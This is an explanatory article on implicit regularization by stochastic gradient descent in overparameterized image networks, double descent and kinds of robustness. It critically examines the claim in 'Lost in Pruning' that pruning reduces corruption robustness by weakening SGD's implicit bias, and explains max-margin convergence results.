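# Implicit regularization by stochastic gradient descent in overparameterized networks and its link to robustness

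## What are overparameterized networks, implicit regularization and robustness?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Most of these are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one unit of the network to the next. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Training adjusts the parameters until the scores agree with the labels on a set of example images. The network generalizes if it then does about as well on test images not used in training.

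Many networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Such networks often do well on new data, even though standard textbooks warn that a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit noise. A common explanation is that the usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tends to end at well-behaved solutions when many solutions fit. Some researchers suggest that this tendency also makes networks robust, meaning accurate on altered or unusual inputs, and that pruning, the removal of parameters from a trained network, weakens the tendency.

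### Training by gradient descent

Training starts from random parameters and reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Write θ for the list of all parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training example i, and L(θ) for the average loss over all n examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so full-batch gradient descent steps the opposite way:

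θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The step size η (also known as the learning rate) sets how far each update moves. SGD makes the same kind of move, but estimates the gradient from a small random batch of B examples:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), with the sum running over the examples i in the batch

B is the batch size. Over many random batches the estimate averages out to the full gradient, but each batch has a random error that tends to be larger when B is small. With 50,000 training images and a batch size of 100, one pass through the data (an epoch) gives 500 SGD updates, compared with one for full-batch gradient descent. These extra updates are a good reason to use SGD, whether or not the noise also leads to a better network.

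### Why many parameter settings fit the same data

Suppose a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ is trained on a single example with two input features, both equal to 1, and a label of 2. The model predicts w₁ + w₂ for this example, so it fits perfectly whenever the weights add up to 2. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all have zero training error. On a new input with features 1 and 0, they predict 1, 2 and 5.

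The same thing happens at scale. Fitting a linear model exactly to n examples with d features means solving n equations in d unknowns. If d is larger than n and no example's features are a linear combination of the others', there are infinitely many solutions for any labels. Neural networks aren't linear, but they are at least as flexible. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input values each. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 102,000 weights, and image classifiers commonly have millions.

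A network with zero training error is an interpolating network. Some differences between interpolating networks don't affect their outputs. For example, in a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones), multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the output. Other differences matter because they lead to different predictions on images outside the training set. It is easy to construct an interpolating network that predicts badly on new images. As Zhang and colleagues point out for linear models, one can add the test examples to the training set with random labels and fit everything. The resulting model fits the real training data perfectly but is useless on the test data.

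### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues' best-known result is an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a randomly chosen class, so that the labels had no relation to the images, and trained standard networks without changing the architecture or the step sizes. Training still succeeded, without slowing drastically. The table gives their figures for training without weight decay, data augmentation or other deliberate aids to generalization. "Inception" and "AlexNet" are small versions of two well-known convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters. The two multilayer perceptrons have no such image-specific structure.

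| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

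The same Inception network, trained by the same procedure, can memorize random labels perfectly, yet when the labels are real it classifies almost 86% of new images correctly, compared with 10% by chance on ten classes. So the capacity to memorize doesn't prevent a network from generalizing. It also doesn't predict how well the network will generalize, since the three-layer perceptron can memorize just as well as Inception but is more than 30 percentage points less accurate on the test images.

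The team also trained networks with only some of the labels randomized. The networks still fit every training label, and test error rose steadily towards chance as the share of random labels grew. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, their network fit 95.20% of the random labels without being tuned for the task.

Much of classical learning theory limits the gap between training and test error based on how well a type of model could fit random labels. These networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so the resulting limit is true but uninformative. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the experimental result but denies that it overturned the theory. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows for the higher-order terms, and it can match pure noise while still giving sensible curves on structured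 data. Older theoretical bounds that depend on how simple the chosen solution is, rather than on everything the model could have fit, cover both his polynomial and the networks. The remaining question is what steers training towards the simple solution.

### Width and double descent

An earlier experiment suggested the same conclusion. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using more and more hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as more were added, although by the textbook account the extra units should only have added room for overfitting.

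To test whether larger networks did better only because they could better represent the right answer, the team trained a tiny network (four hidden units on MNIST) and changed every label in the data to match its predictions, so that a network of that size could fit the labels exactly. Test error still fell as width increased, even when they randomized five percent of those labels. They guessed that the optimization was implicitly favouring solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights. They also tried batch conjugate gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step and so has no sampling noise, and saw almost identical behaviour. This is an early hint that the random batches may not be the important factor, though the networks were small and the images were shrunk to 100 pixels.

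*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) combines the textbook account and the newer observations in one curve. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero. Past the threshold, test error falls again. This pattern is called double descent. The paper's clearest case was a model with a fixed random first layer and an adjustable second layer, trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. With 10,000 random features, the model could only just fit the data, and its predictions were worthless. With many more features, its error dropped below that of the best smaller model.

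Intuitively, a model at the threshold has essentially one way to fit the data, including the noise, and this distorts the function it learns. A much larger model has many ways to fit the data, some of them smooth. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post by a later team, illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000 fit by gradient descent, which passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

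In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the pattern in convolutional networks, in ResNets (deep image classifiers with shortcut connections between layers) and in transformers, the architecture behind language models. It appeared with SGD and also with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. Wrong labels in the training set made the peak much more prominent. With clean labels, test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off around the threshold, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it still peaked. Training time matters as well as parameter count, because a network that trains for longer can fit more examples. The test error of one large network can therefore fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

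It is doubtful how much of this applies to the largest current models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because practitioners stop training early. Wilson adds that many large language models are not overparameterized.

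These observations did not explain why larger networks generalize. Belkin and colleagues also saw double descent in random forests, which average many decision trees and involve no gradient descent. Nakkiran and colleagues called the mechanism in deep networks an important open question. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute the benefit of extra width in their experiments on very small training sets to SGD, while Wilson argues that networks can generalize without any special benefit from stochastic optimization.

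### Implicit bias, implicit regularization and explicit regularization

Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others, even though no term in the loss favors them. In the two-weight model from earlier, both features equal 1, so every gradient descent update changes both weights by the same amount. Training that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1). The weights (5, −3) give the same loss, but gradient descent never reaches them from that starting point.

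This bias helps if both features contribute equally to the label, because (1, 1) is then the right answer. If only the first feature matters, the right answer is (2, 0), and the bias has led training away from it. Implicit regularization is an implicit bias that helps, either by lowering test error or by making the network less sensitive to changes in its input. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) uses the two terms as synonyms, as many researchers do. This usage makes it easy to assume that a bias in SGD improves the network, which needs separate evidence.

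Explicit regularization is a deliberate addition to training, meant to improve behaviour on new data. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights, usually by adding a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Data augmentation trains on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of explicit regularizers raised accuracy by 18 points, from 59.80% to 77.84%. Even without them, accuracy was far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so most of it came from something else. Since the experiment left both the architecture and the optimizer in place, it doesn't show which of them was responsible.

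### Three kinds of robustness

Ordinary test accuracy is measured on new images from the same source as the training images. Robustness concerns harder cases, and the word covers several properties.

Corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs altered by noise, blur, weather and similar changes that no attacker has chosen. A photograph of a dog taken through fog is a typical case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test made of corrupted ImageNet pictures.

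Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs altered by small changes chosen to cause errors. For example, an attacker with access to the classifier could take a clear photograph of a dog and search for the pixel changes, each below a fixed limit, that raise the loss the most. The picture would look the same to a person, but the classifier may now label it a truck. Random noise of the same size usually wouldn't cause an error, because its direction isn't chosen to raise the loss.

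Resistance to spurious features concerns images that nobody has tampered with after training. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in use. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes the standard example, Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds mostly on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies only on the background will be right most of the time but will misclassify waterbirds on land. Average accuracy can hide this, so researchers also report accuracy on the worst group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) collects results in which Just Train Twice, a method designed to counter this problem, averages 93.3% on Waterbirds but only 86.7% on the worst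 group.

A result on one kind of robustness need not carry over to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) argues that the two are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reviewed the literature on whether training on adversarial examples helps against corruptions and found it divided, with results that varied by type of attack and type of corruption. Any claim that SGD or extra parameters make networks "more robust" therefore needs to specify the kind of robustness.

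### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network, usually to save memory or computation. Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero. The simplest method is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they contribute least. The pruned network keeps its shape and takes less space to store, but it runs faster only on software or hardware that can skip the zeros.

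Filter pruning removes whole filters from a convolutional network. A layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels across 64 input channels, has 36,864 weights. Dropping one filter removes 576 of them, along with one input channel of the next layer and the weights applied to it. The result is an ordinary, smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. But this method is cruder than removing individual weights, because it removes useful weights along with useless ones.

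Either kind of cut tends to lower accuracy, so practitioners usually retrain afterwards. They keep the removed parameters at zero and run SGD on the rest until accuracy recovers. Many repeat the cycle, since several small cuts with retraining in between usually reduce accuracy less than a single large one. Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves 80% after one round, 64% after two and about 11% after ten. By then the pruned network is smaller than the original and has also had ten extra rounds of SGD.

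## Why would removing parameters make a network less robust?

A pruned network can match the original on ordinary test images and still make more mistakes on noisy or blurred ones. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) found this in most of the nine image networks they pruned. They suggested that pruned networks are less robust partly because SGD provides less implicit regularization when a network has fewer parameters.

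### The argument in five premises

The explanation takes up only a few sentences of the paper. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Many parameter settings fit the training data, and SGD prefers some of them to others.
2. The settings that SGD prefers generalize better than the alternatives.
3. This benefit grows with the number of parameters.
4. The same preference makes networks more robust, so they cope better with inputs unlike the training data.
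5. Pruning lowers the number of parameters, which weakens the preference and the robustness that comes with it.

The paper takes its claims about generalization from earlier work. For the claim that stochastic training regularizes networks, it appeals to "conventional wisdom" and cites, among others, the width experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues. For the claim that the effect grows with parameter count, it cites the double descent results of Belkin and colleagues and of Nakkiran and colleagues. These sources don't fully support the argument, because width also helped without sampling noise, and double descent also appeared without gradient descent. The fact that larger models often generalize better therefore doesn't show that SGD regularizes them more.

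Better generalization doesn't guarantee better robustness. Suppose fur texture is the best cue for telling cats from dogs in clean photographs. A training procedure that favours this cue will lower ordinary test error, but the cue becomes useless once noise covers the texture. So even if SGD's implicit regularization helps on clean images, researchers still have to test whether it helps on corrupted ones.

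### How the study pruned and tested its networks

Six of the nine networks classify CIFAR-10 images. Three of these are ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers. The other three are VGG16, a plain convolutional network; DenseNet22, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers; and WRN16-8, a wide ResNet with few layers and many filters in each. ResNet18 and ResNet101 classify ImageNet images. The ninth network, DeeplabV3, labels every pixel in Pascal VOC photographs with the kind of object it belongs to.

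The team compared four ways of choosing what to remove:

- Weight thresholding is the simple method of removing the smallest weights, applied to the whole network at once.
- SiPP (sensitivity-informed pruning) also removes individual weights, but first multiplies each weight by the strength of the signal passing through it, which it estimates from a small batch of images. A large weight on a connection that is usually silent can therefore go early.
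- Filter thresholding removes the filters whose weights have the smallest total absolute value, and takes the same share from every layer.
- PFP (provable filter pruning) scores each filter by its largest effect on the next layer, and uses theoretical error guarantees to decide how much each layer can lose.

The team first trained each network to completion with SGD. They then pruned and retrained it in repeated cycles, using the original number of epochs and step-size schedule each time. A full training run for ResNet20 lasts 182 epochs, so after five cycles the pruned network has trained for 1,092 epochs, six times as many as the original, unpruned network.

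Weight thresholding removed about 85% of ResNet20's weights without raising its test error on clean images. It also removed about 98% of VGG16's weights, and that network's error on clean images fell by one percentage point.

The team then tested the networks on images with random pixel noise of various strengths, and on CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and VOC-C at severity level 3 out of 5. These three benchmarks apply the same families of corruption to CIFAR-10, ImageNet and VOC. All these tests measure corruption robustness. The team didn't run adversarial attacks, and described the earlier evidence on how pruning affects adversarial robustness as inconclusive.

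### Prune potential and excess error

Liebenwein and colleagues introduced two measures to compare a pruned network with its parent. The prune potential of a network with parameters θ, on a data distribution D, is the largest fraction of parameters that pruning can remove while the error on D rises by no more than a margin δ:

P(θ, D) = max (1 − ‖c‖₀ / ‖θ‖₀), subject to Err_D(pruned) − Err_D(unpruned) ≤ δ

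Here c is a mask, a list with a 1 for each parameter kept and a 0 for each one removed, and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. The pruned network uses its weights after retraining. In practice, the maximum runs only over the networks that the prune-and-retrain cycle produced. The team set δ to 0.5 percentage points.

For example, if the parent gets 20% of foggy images wrong, its prune potential for fog is the largest share of parameters that can be removed while keeping the error on foggy images at 20.5% or less. Even if fog is hard for every network, that alone doesn't lower the prune potential, because the pruned network is compared with its parent on the same images.

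Excess error is the rise in a network's error when the test data change from D to an altered distribution D′:

e(θ, D′) = Err_D′(θ) − Err_D(θ)

Suppose the parent network gets 9% of clean images and 25% of corrupted images wrong, so its excess error is 16 points. A pruned version gets 9.4% and 27.4% wrong, so its excess error is 18 points. The difference of 2 points is the extra harm that corruption does to the pruned network, beyond the 0.4 points that pruning adds to its error on clean images. If this difference were always zero, clean test accuracy would be a reliable guide to how far one can prune.

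### Results on corrupted images

The table gives the prune potential of each network under weight thresholding. The last column is for whichever corruption allowed the least pruning.

| Network | Dataset | Clean images | Corrupted images, average | Corrupted images, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 82.3% | 4.6% |
| ResNet110 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
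| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet22 | CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 76.0% | 24.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| DeeplabV3 | Pascal VOC | 58.9% | 11.6% | 0.0% |

The prune potential depends heavily on the type of image corruption. For ResNet20, accuracy under JPEG compression followed nearly the same curve as accuracy on clean images, while Gaussian, impulse and shot noise reduced the prune potential almost to zero. The prune potential also fell to zero as random noise increased, even though a person could still easily recognize the images.

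WRN16-8 is the clearest exception. Both WRN16-8 and VGG16 can lose about 98% of their weights when the test images are clean, but only WRN16-8 can lose nearly as many when the images are corrupted. Random noise didn't reduce its prune potential at all. The team tentatively suggests that a wide network spreads the noise across each layer, and that a shallow one has fewer layers in which to amplify it. They describe WRN16-8 as "genuinely" overparameterized, and propose measuring overparameterization by the average or lowest prune potential over many kinds of test data.

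A prune potential of zero means only that even the smallest cut tested lowered accuracy by more than half a point, so it can reflect a small loss. Excess error is a better measure of the loss's size. For ResNet20, the difference in excess error between the pruned network and its parent reached about 2 points with weight pruning and 3 points with filter pruning, and it tended to grow with the share of parameters removed. WRN16-8 and ResNet101 showed little of this trend.

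A fixed margin is also harder to meet when errors are common. If pruning raised every error rate by 4% of its value, an error of 9% would become 9.36%, which is within the 0.5-point margin, but an error of 25% would become 26% and exceed it. Such a network would have a lower prune potential on corrupted images even though pruning had harmed it in the same proportion everywhere. The team repeated the ResNet20 analysis with margins from 0 to 5 points and still saw large differences between corruptions, so the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5, although any margin in percentage points has this problem.

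Filter pruning generally gave lower prune potentials than weight pruning. Prune potential was usually higher on clean images than on corrupted ones, but the reverse was true for DenseNet22 under filter thresholding, where the network could lose 47.4% of its parameters on clean images and 58.2% on corrupted ones.

Later work doesn't settle whether pruned networks in general lose corruption robustness. *A Winning Hand* (2021) reports that some pruning methods produce networks that outperform the unpruned ones on CIFAR-10-C, while Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, found that in several cases pruned networks were less robust even though they matched the unpruned networks' clean accuracy.

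### Pruned networks stay close to their parents

Liebenwein and colleagues used two tests to check whether a pruned network does worse on corrupted images because pruning and retraining have turned it into a quite different classifier. Each test used a separately trained, full-size network of the same design for comparison.

In the first test, they blanked out the pixels of an image one by one, always choosing the pixel that mattered least to a network's confidence, until only 10% remained. They did this for 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and showed the remaining pixels to the other networks. Pixels that let the parent classify an image confidently also let its pruned versions do so, but not the separately trained network. In the second test, they added random noise to 1,000 test images, 100 times each, and counted how often two networks predicted the same label. Pruned networks agreed with their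 parent more often than the separately trained network did. The resemblance weakened as more parameters were removed, and it broke down when ResNet20 had lost 98% of its weights, well past the point where it could maintain its accuracy on unaltered images.

This makes the argument about SGD harder to state. The parent network trained with all its parameters, so its solution should already include any benefit of SGD that depends on size. The pruned network starts from that solution and keeps much of its behaviour. If weaker implicit regularization makes the pruned network less robust, the loss must happen during retraining, as SGD moves the remaining weights. Alternatively, pruning itself may reduce robustness by removing weights that matter little for clean images but help with noisy ones. Measuring robustness before and after each round of retraining could distinguish these explanations,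 but the team defined its measures only for retrained networks.

### Retraining with corrupted images

The team next asked whether small networks can be robust at all. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with corrupted images mixed into the training data, both for the parent networks and for every round of retraining. The main text mentions nine corruptions, but the appendix lists eight (impulse noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, contrast, elastic distortion and pixelation) plus the option of leaving the image clean. The program picked one of these nine options at random for each training image.

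For testing, they held out Gaussian noise, defocus and glass blur, brightness, fog, frost and JPEG compression, as well as CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of uncorrupted test images. The table compares the average prune potential on altered images with and without this change to training. The comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary training cover all the corruptions, while those for the changed training cover only the held-out set.

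| Network | Weight thresholding, ordinary training | Weight thresholding, training with corruptions | Filter thresholding, ordinary training | Filter thresholding, training with corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 66.7% | 84.7% | 55.3% | 34.4% |
| ResNet56 | 82.3% | 91.3% | 64.8% | 77.1% |
| ResNet110 | 77.9% | 93.2% | 68.5% | 81.7% |
| VGG16 | 80.9% | 97.0% | 66.3% | 41.5% |
| DenseNet22 | 76.0% | 72.7% | 58.2% | 20.0% |
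| WRN16-8 | 95.7% | 97.0% | 75.7% | 64.8% |

With weight pruning, five of the six networks could lose more parameters than before, and VGG16 regained almost all of its prune potential on clean images. In most networks, the link between the share of parameters removed and the extra error on corrupted images almost disappeared, but it remained in small ones such as ResNet20.

In the experiment behind Liebenwein and colleagues' conclusion about SGD, ResNet20 could lose about 85% of its weights and still handle clean images after ordinary training. It could also lose about 85% and still handle corrupted images if its training included corruptions. The remaining 15% must therefore be enough for both kinds of image, so if the pruned network isn't robust after ordinary retraining, the problem must lie in which solution the training reached. They argue that the larger network had been getting some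 robustness from implicit regularization by SGD, and that pruning took this away. Data augmentation, an explicit form of regularization, then restored much of the lost robustness. They describe this as trading one kind of regularization for the other.

Augmentation protects only against changes that somebody thought to include, or changes similar to them. Implicit regularization, if it works as hypothesized, also helps with changes that nobody foresaw. Pruning would then remove some of this broader protection, and augmenting with any list of corruptions could not fully replace it.

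### Does the evidence point to SGD?

The inference about capacity is reasonable for weight pruning, but the filter-pruning results count against it. Under filter thresholding, training with corruptions lowered the prune potential of four of the six networks. ResNet20 averaged only 44.0% even on the kinds of images it had trained on, compared with 65.0% for clean images after ordinary training. This is what one would expect if handling many corruptions takes more capacity and a network with fewer filters has too little of it. It doesn't mean that augmentation made the pruned networks less accurate on corrupted images, since their parents had the same training and the accuracy they had to match may have risen.

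Even where the pruned network has enough capacity, its recovery doesn't show what it had lost, because training on noisy images should help it handle noise whatever caused the weakness. Suppose pruning removes weights that are rarely needed for clean images. Retraining on clean images would do little to restore their function, but adding noisy images to the training data would restore it, and robustness would return. This explanation fits the results as well as the paper's does, and it doesn't require SGD to have any special preference.

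Connecting the loss of robustness to SGD would require experiments that vary SGD. The researchers trained every network using SGD with momentum (which carries over part of the previous update) and weight decay. They didn't train any with full-batch gradient descent, or vary the batch size or step size to see whether noisier training widened the gap between pruned and unpruned networks. Because every network used weight decay, the clean-data experiments also didn't separate implicit regularization from explicit regularization.

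The appendices add more networks and pruning methods, but not the controls that would separate parameter count from the other effects of pruning. One missing control is a small dense (unpruned) network trained from scratch with as many parameters as the pruned one. If parameter count is what matters, the two should be about equally robust. Kim later included a small dense network that did about 10 points worse than a pruned one on corrupted images, but it also did about 6 points worse on clean images, so the comparison doesn't separate robustness from overall accuracy.

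Another missing control is a full-size network with the same extra training. Each pruning cycle adds a complete training run and restarts the step-size schedule, while the parent network gets only one run. The extra training could raise or lower robustness. Jin, Carbin and colleagues later ran this control for clean test accuracy in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022). They found that a VGG16 retrained on the same schedule with all its weights did about as well as the pruned versions until fewer than about 1% of the weights remained.

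Parameter count alone doesn't easily explain why pruning made only VGG16 much less robust, since about the same share of weights was removed from VGG16 and WRN16-8. Parameter count could still matter if WRN16-8 had parameters to spare after pruning, and the original study offers a similar explanation. But that surplus is inferred from the fact that WRN16-8 stayed robust, so it can't also serve as independent evidence for why the network did. *Efficient Deep Learning*, Liebenwein's (2021) doctoral thesis, also reports that pruning can improve training and generalization in certain applications.

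The authors acknowledge another weakness, which is that the held-out corruptions resemble the training ones. Noise, blur, weather and digital effects all appear in both the training set and the test set. Training on shot noise and impulse noise helps a network considerably with Gaussian noise. The authors suspect that very different corruptions, or adversarial inputs, would bring back the larger losses. That would support their practical warning about unforeseen changes, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

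The paper's wording becomes more confident than these results justify. Its review of earlier work says that pruned networks suffer more from altered data "possibly due to" reduced implicit regularization. After the retraining experiment, the paper says it "can confirm" that more parameters amplify implicit regularization, in the sense that pruned networks suffer disproportionately on altered data. But the explanation was supposed to account for that observation, so the observation can't also confirm it. The paper's main claim, that test accuracy alone doesn't show how far one can safely prune, doesn't depend on implicit regularization, which the abstract and conclusion don't mention.

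The paper advises practitioners not to prune at all if the data may change in unexpected ways during use, to prune moderately if they know some of the changes in advance, and to prune fully only if training and pruning can account for all of them. It also recommends data augmentation during retraining to make more pruning possible. For safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, it proposes holding out whole types of data for testing, in addition to the usual held-out images.

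## How does gradient descent choose among solutions that fit the data?

Gradient descent is biased toward some solutions over others even without sampling noise. This is easiest to see in a linear model, where one can work out by hand which solution training reaches.

### The solution closest to the starting point

Suppose a linear model is trained on a single example with features x = (1, 2) and label y = 5. The model predicts w₁ + 2w₂, so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example. With the loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient is (w·x − y)x, which is the prediction error times the input. Every update therefore moves the weights parallel to (1, 2).

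Suppose the step size is 0.1. Starting from (0, 0), the prediction is 0, which is 5 too low, so the first update moves the weights to (0.5, 1) and the second to (0.75, 1.5). Each update halves the error, and the weights converge to (1, 2). Starting from (4, −2), the prediction is also 0, so the updates are identical and take the weights through (4.5, −1) and (4.75, −0.5) to (5, 0).

Both solutions fit perfectly, but they differ in how sensitive they are to changes in the input. If the input moves by a distance of 1, the prediction of a linear model changes by at most the Euclidean norm (the length) of w. This is √5, or about 2.24, for (1, 2), and 5 for (5, 0). The solution (1, 2) is the least sensitive fit because it is the point on the line nearest the origin. The same algorithm on the same data can therefore reach the least sensitive fit or one more than twice as sensitive, depending on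 where it starts.

With more examples, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change in the weights is one too. In linear algebra terms, the change stays in the span of the inputs. Call the starting weights w₀ and the final weights w*, and let w′ be any other exact fit. Since w′ and w* make the same predictions on every training input, the difference between them is perpendicular to all those inputs, and so to the whole path of training. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

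‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w* − w₀‖² + ‖w′ − w*‖²

so w* is closer to the start than any other fit. If training starts at zero, w* is the fit with the smallest norm. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) use the same argument for matrices in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*.

In linear regression, SGD ends at the same w* as full-batch gradient descent if it reaches zero training error. A random batch changes which training inputs contribute to an update, but the update is still a weighted sum of training inputs. The random batches therefore don't affect which solution SGD finds, and full-batch gradient descent has the same implicit regularization.

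This small model also shows how pruning could make a model more sensitive without weakening the bias. If we remove the smaller weight from (1, 2) and retrain from (0, 2), the only fit left is (0, 2.5), which has a sensitivity of 2.5. Gradient descent still ends at the nearest available fit, but pruning has removed the less sensitive ones.

In models that are not linear in their parameters, the size of the starting weights can affect which solution gradient descent finds, even when the starting predictions don't change. Vardi describes a linear predictor in which each weight is a difference of two squares, u² − v², with every u and v starting at the same value α, so the predictor starts at zero whatever α is. A very small α leads to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and a very large α leads to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. In the example above, these are (0, 2.5)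 and (1, 2), respectively.

### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. With labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u = y(w·x) is positive when the model gets the class right. If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss further, so no finite w minimizes the loss. The weights therefore keep growing, and there is no final solution to compare with the initial weights. But the predicted class depends only on the direction of w, which does converge.

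Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out where in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. After t steps of full-batch gradient descent, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example, and the remainder ρ(t) grows too slowly to affect the direction in the long run. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, which puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Unlike the regression result, this one holds for any starting point, provided that the step size is small enough.

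Because the loss has an exponential tail, each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e⁻ᵘ. An example with u = 10 therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with u = 20, which is farther from the boundary. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, known as support vectors. The weights become a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients, the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

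The team illustrated this with a small dataset whose support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), labelled +1, and their mirror images through the origin, labelled −1. The direction (1, 0) classifies these four points correctly with a margin of 0.5. Gradient descent converged towards the direction (1, 1), which has a margin of √2 (about 1.41).

Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance to that direction shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. The margin can therefore keep improving long after the loss looks negligible. According to Vardi, a later proof by Shamir shows that good generalization doesn't require training that long, because the predictor has a large enough margin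 on enough of the data much earlier.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and momentum, though their theorem doesn't cover that case. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out validation images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because growing weights make the network more confident about every image, including those it gets wrong. Stopping training when the validation loss rose would have missed the small gain in accuracy.

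Random batches don't change the limit here either. In the team's experiments, training with SGD and with momentum approached the same direction, and Nacson and colleagues proved the result for SGD in a follow-up paper. Rosset and colleagues had shown in 2004 that minimizing the same kind of loss with weight decay also gives the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero, so in this setting the implicit bias of gradient descent has the same effect as a vanishingly small amount of weight decay.

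### Networks with more than one layer

Lyu and Li (2019) extended the result to homogeneous deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ. A plain ReLU network with k layers is homogeneous of order k if it has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input). For example, doubling every weight in such a network with three layers multiplies its output by eight.

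Because scaling up the weights would inflate the margin without changing any predicted class, Lyu and Li use a normalized margin:

γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖ᵏ

Their theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of γ never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of θ changes. This smoothed version approaches γ as training continues. Any direction that θ converges to satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of minimizing ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

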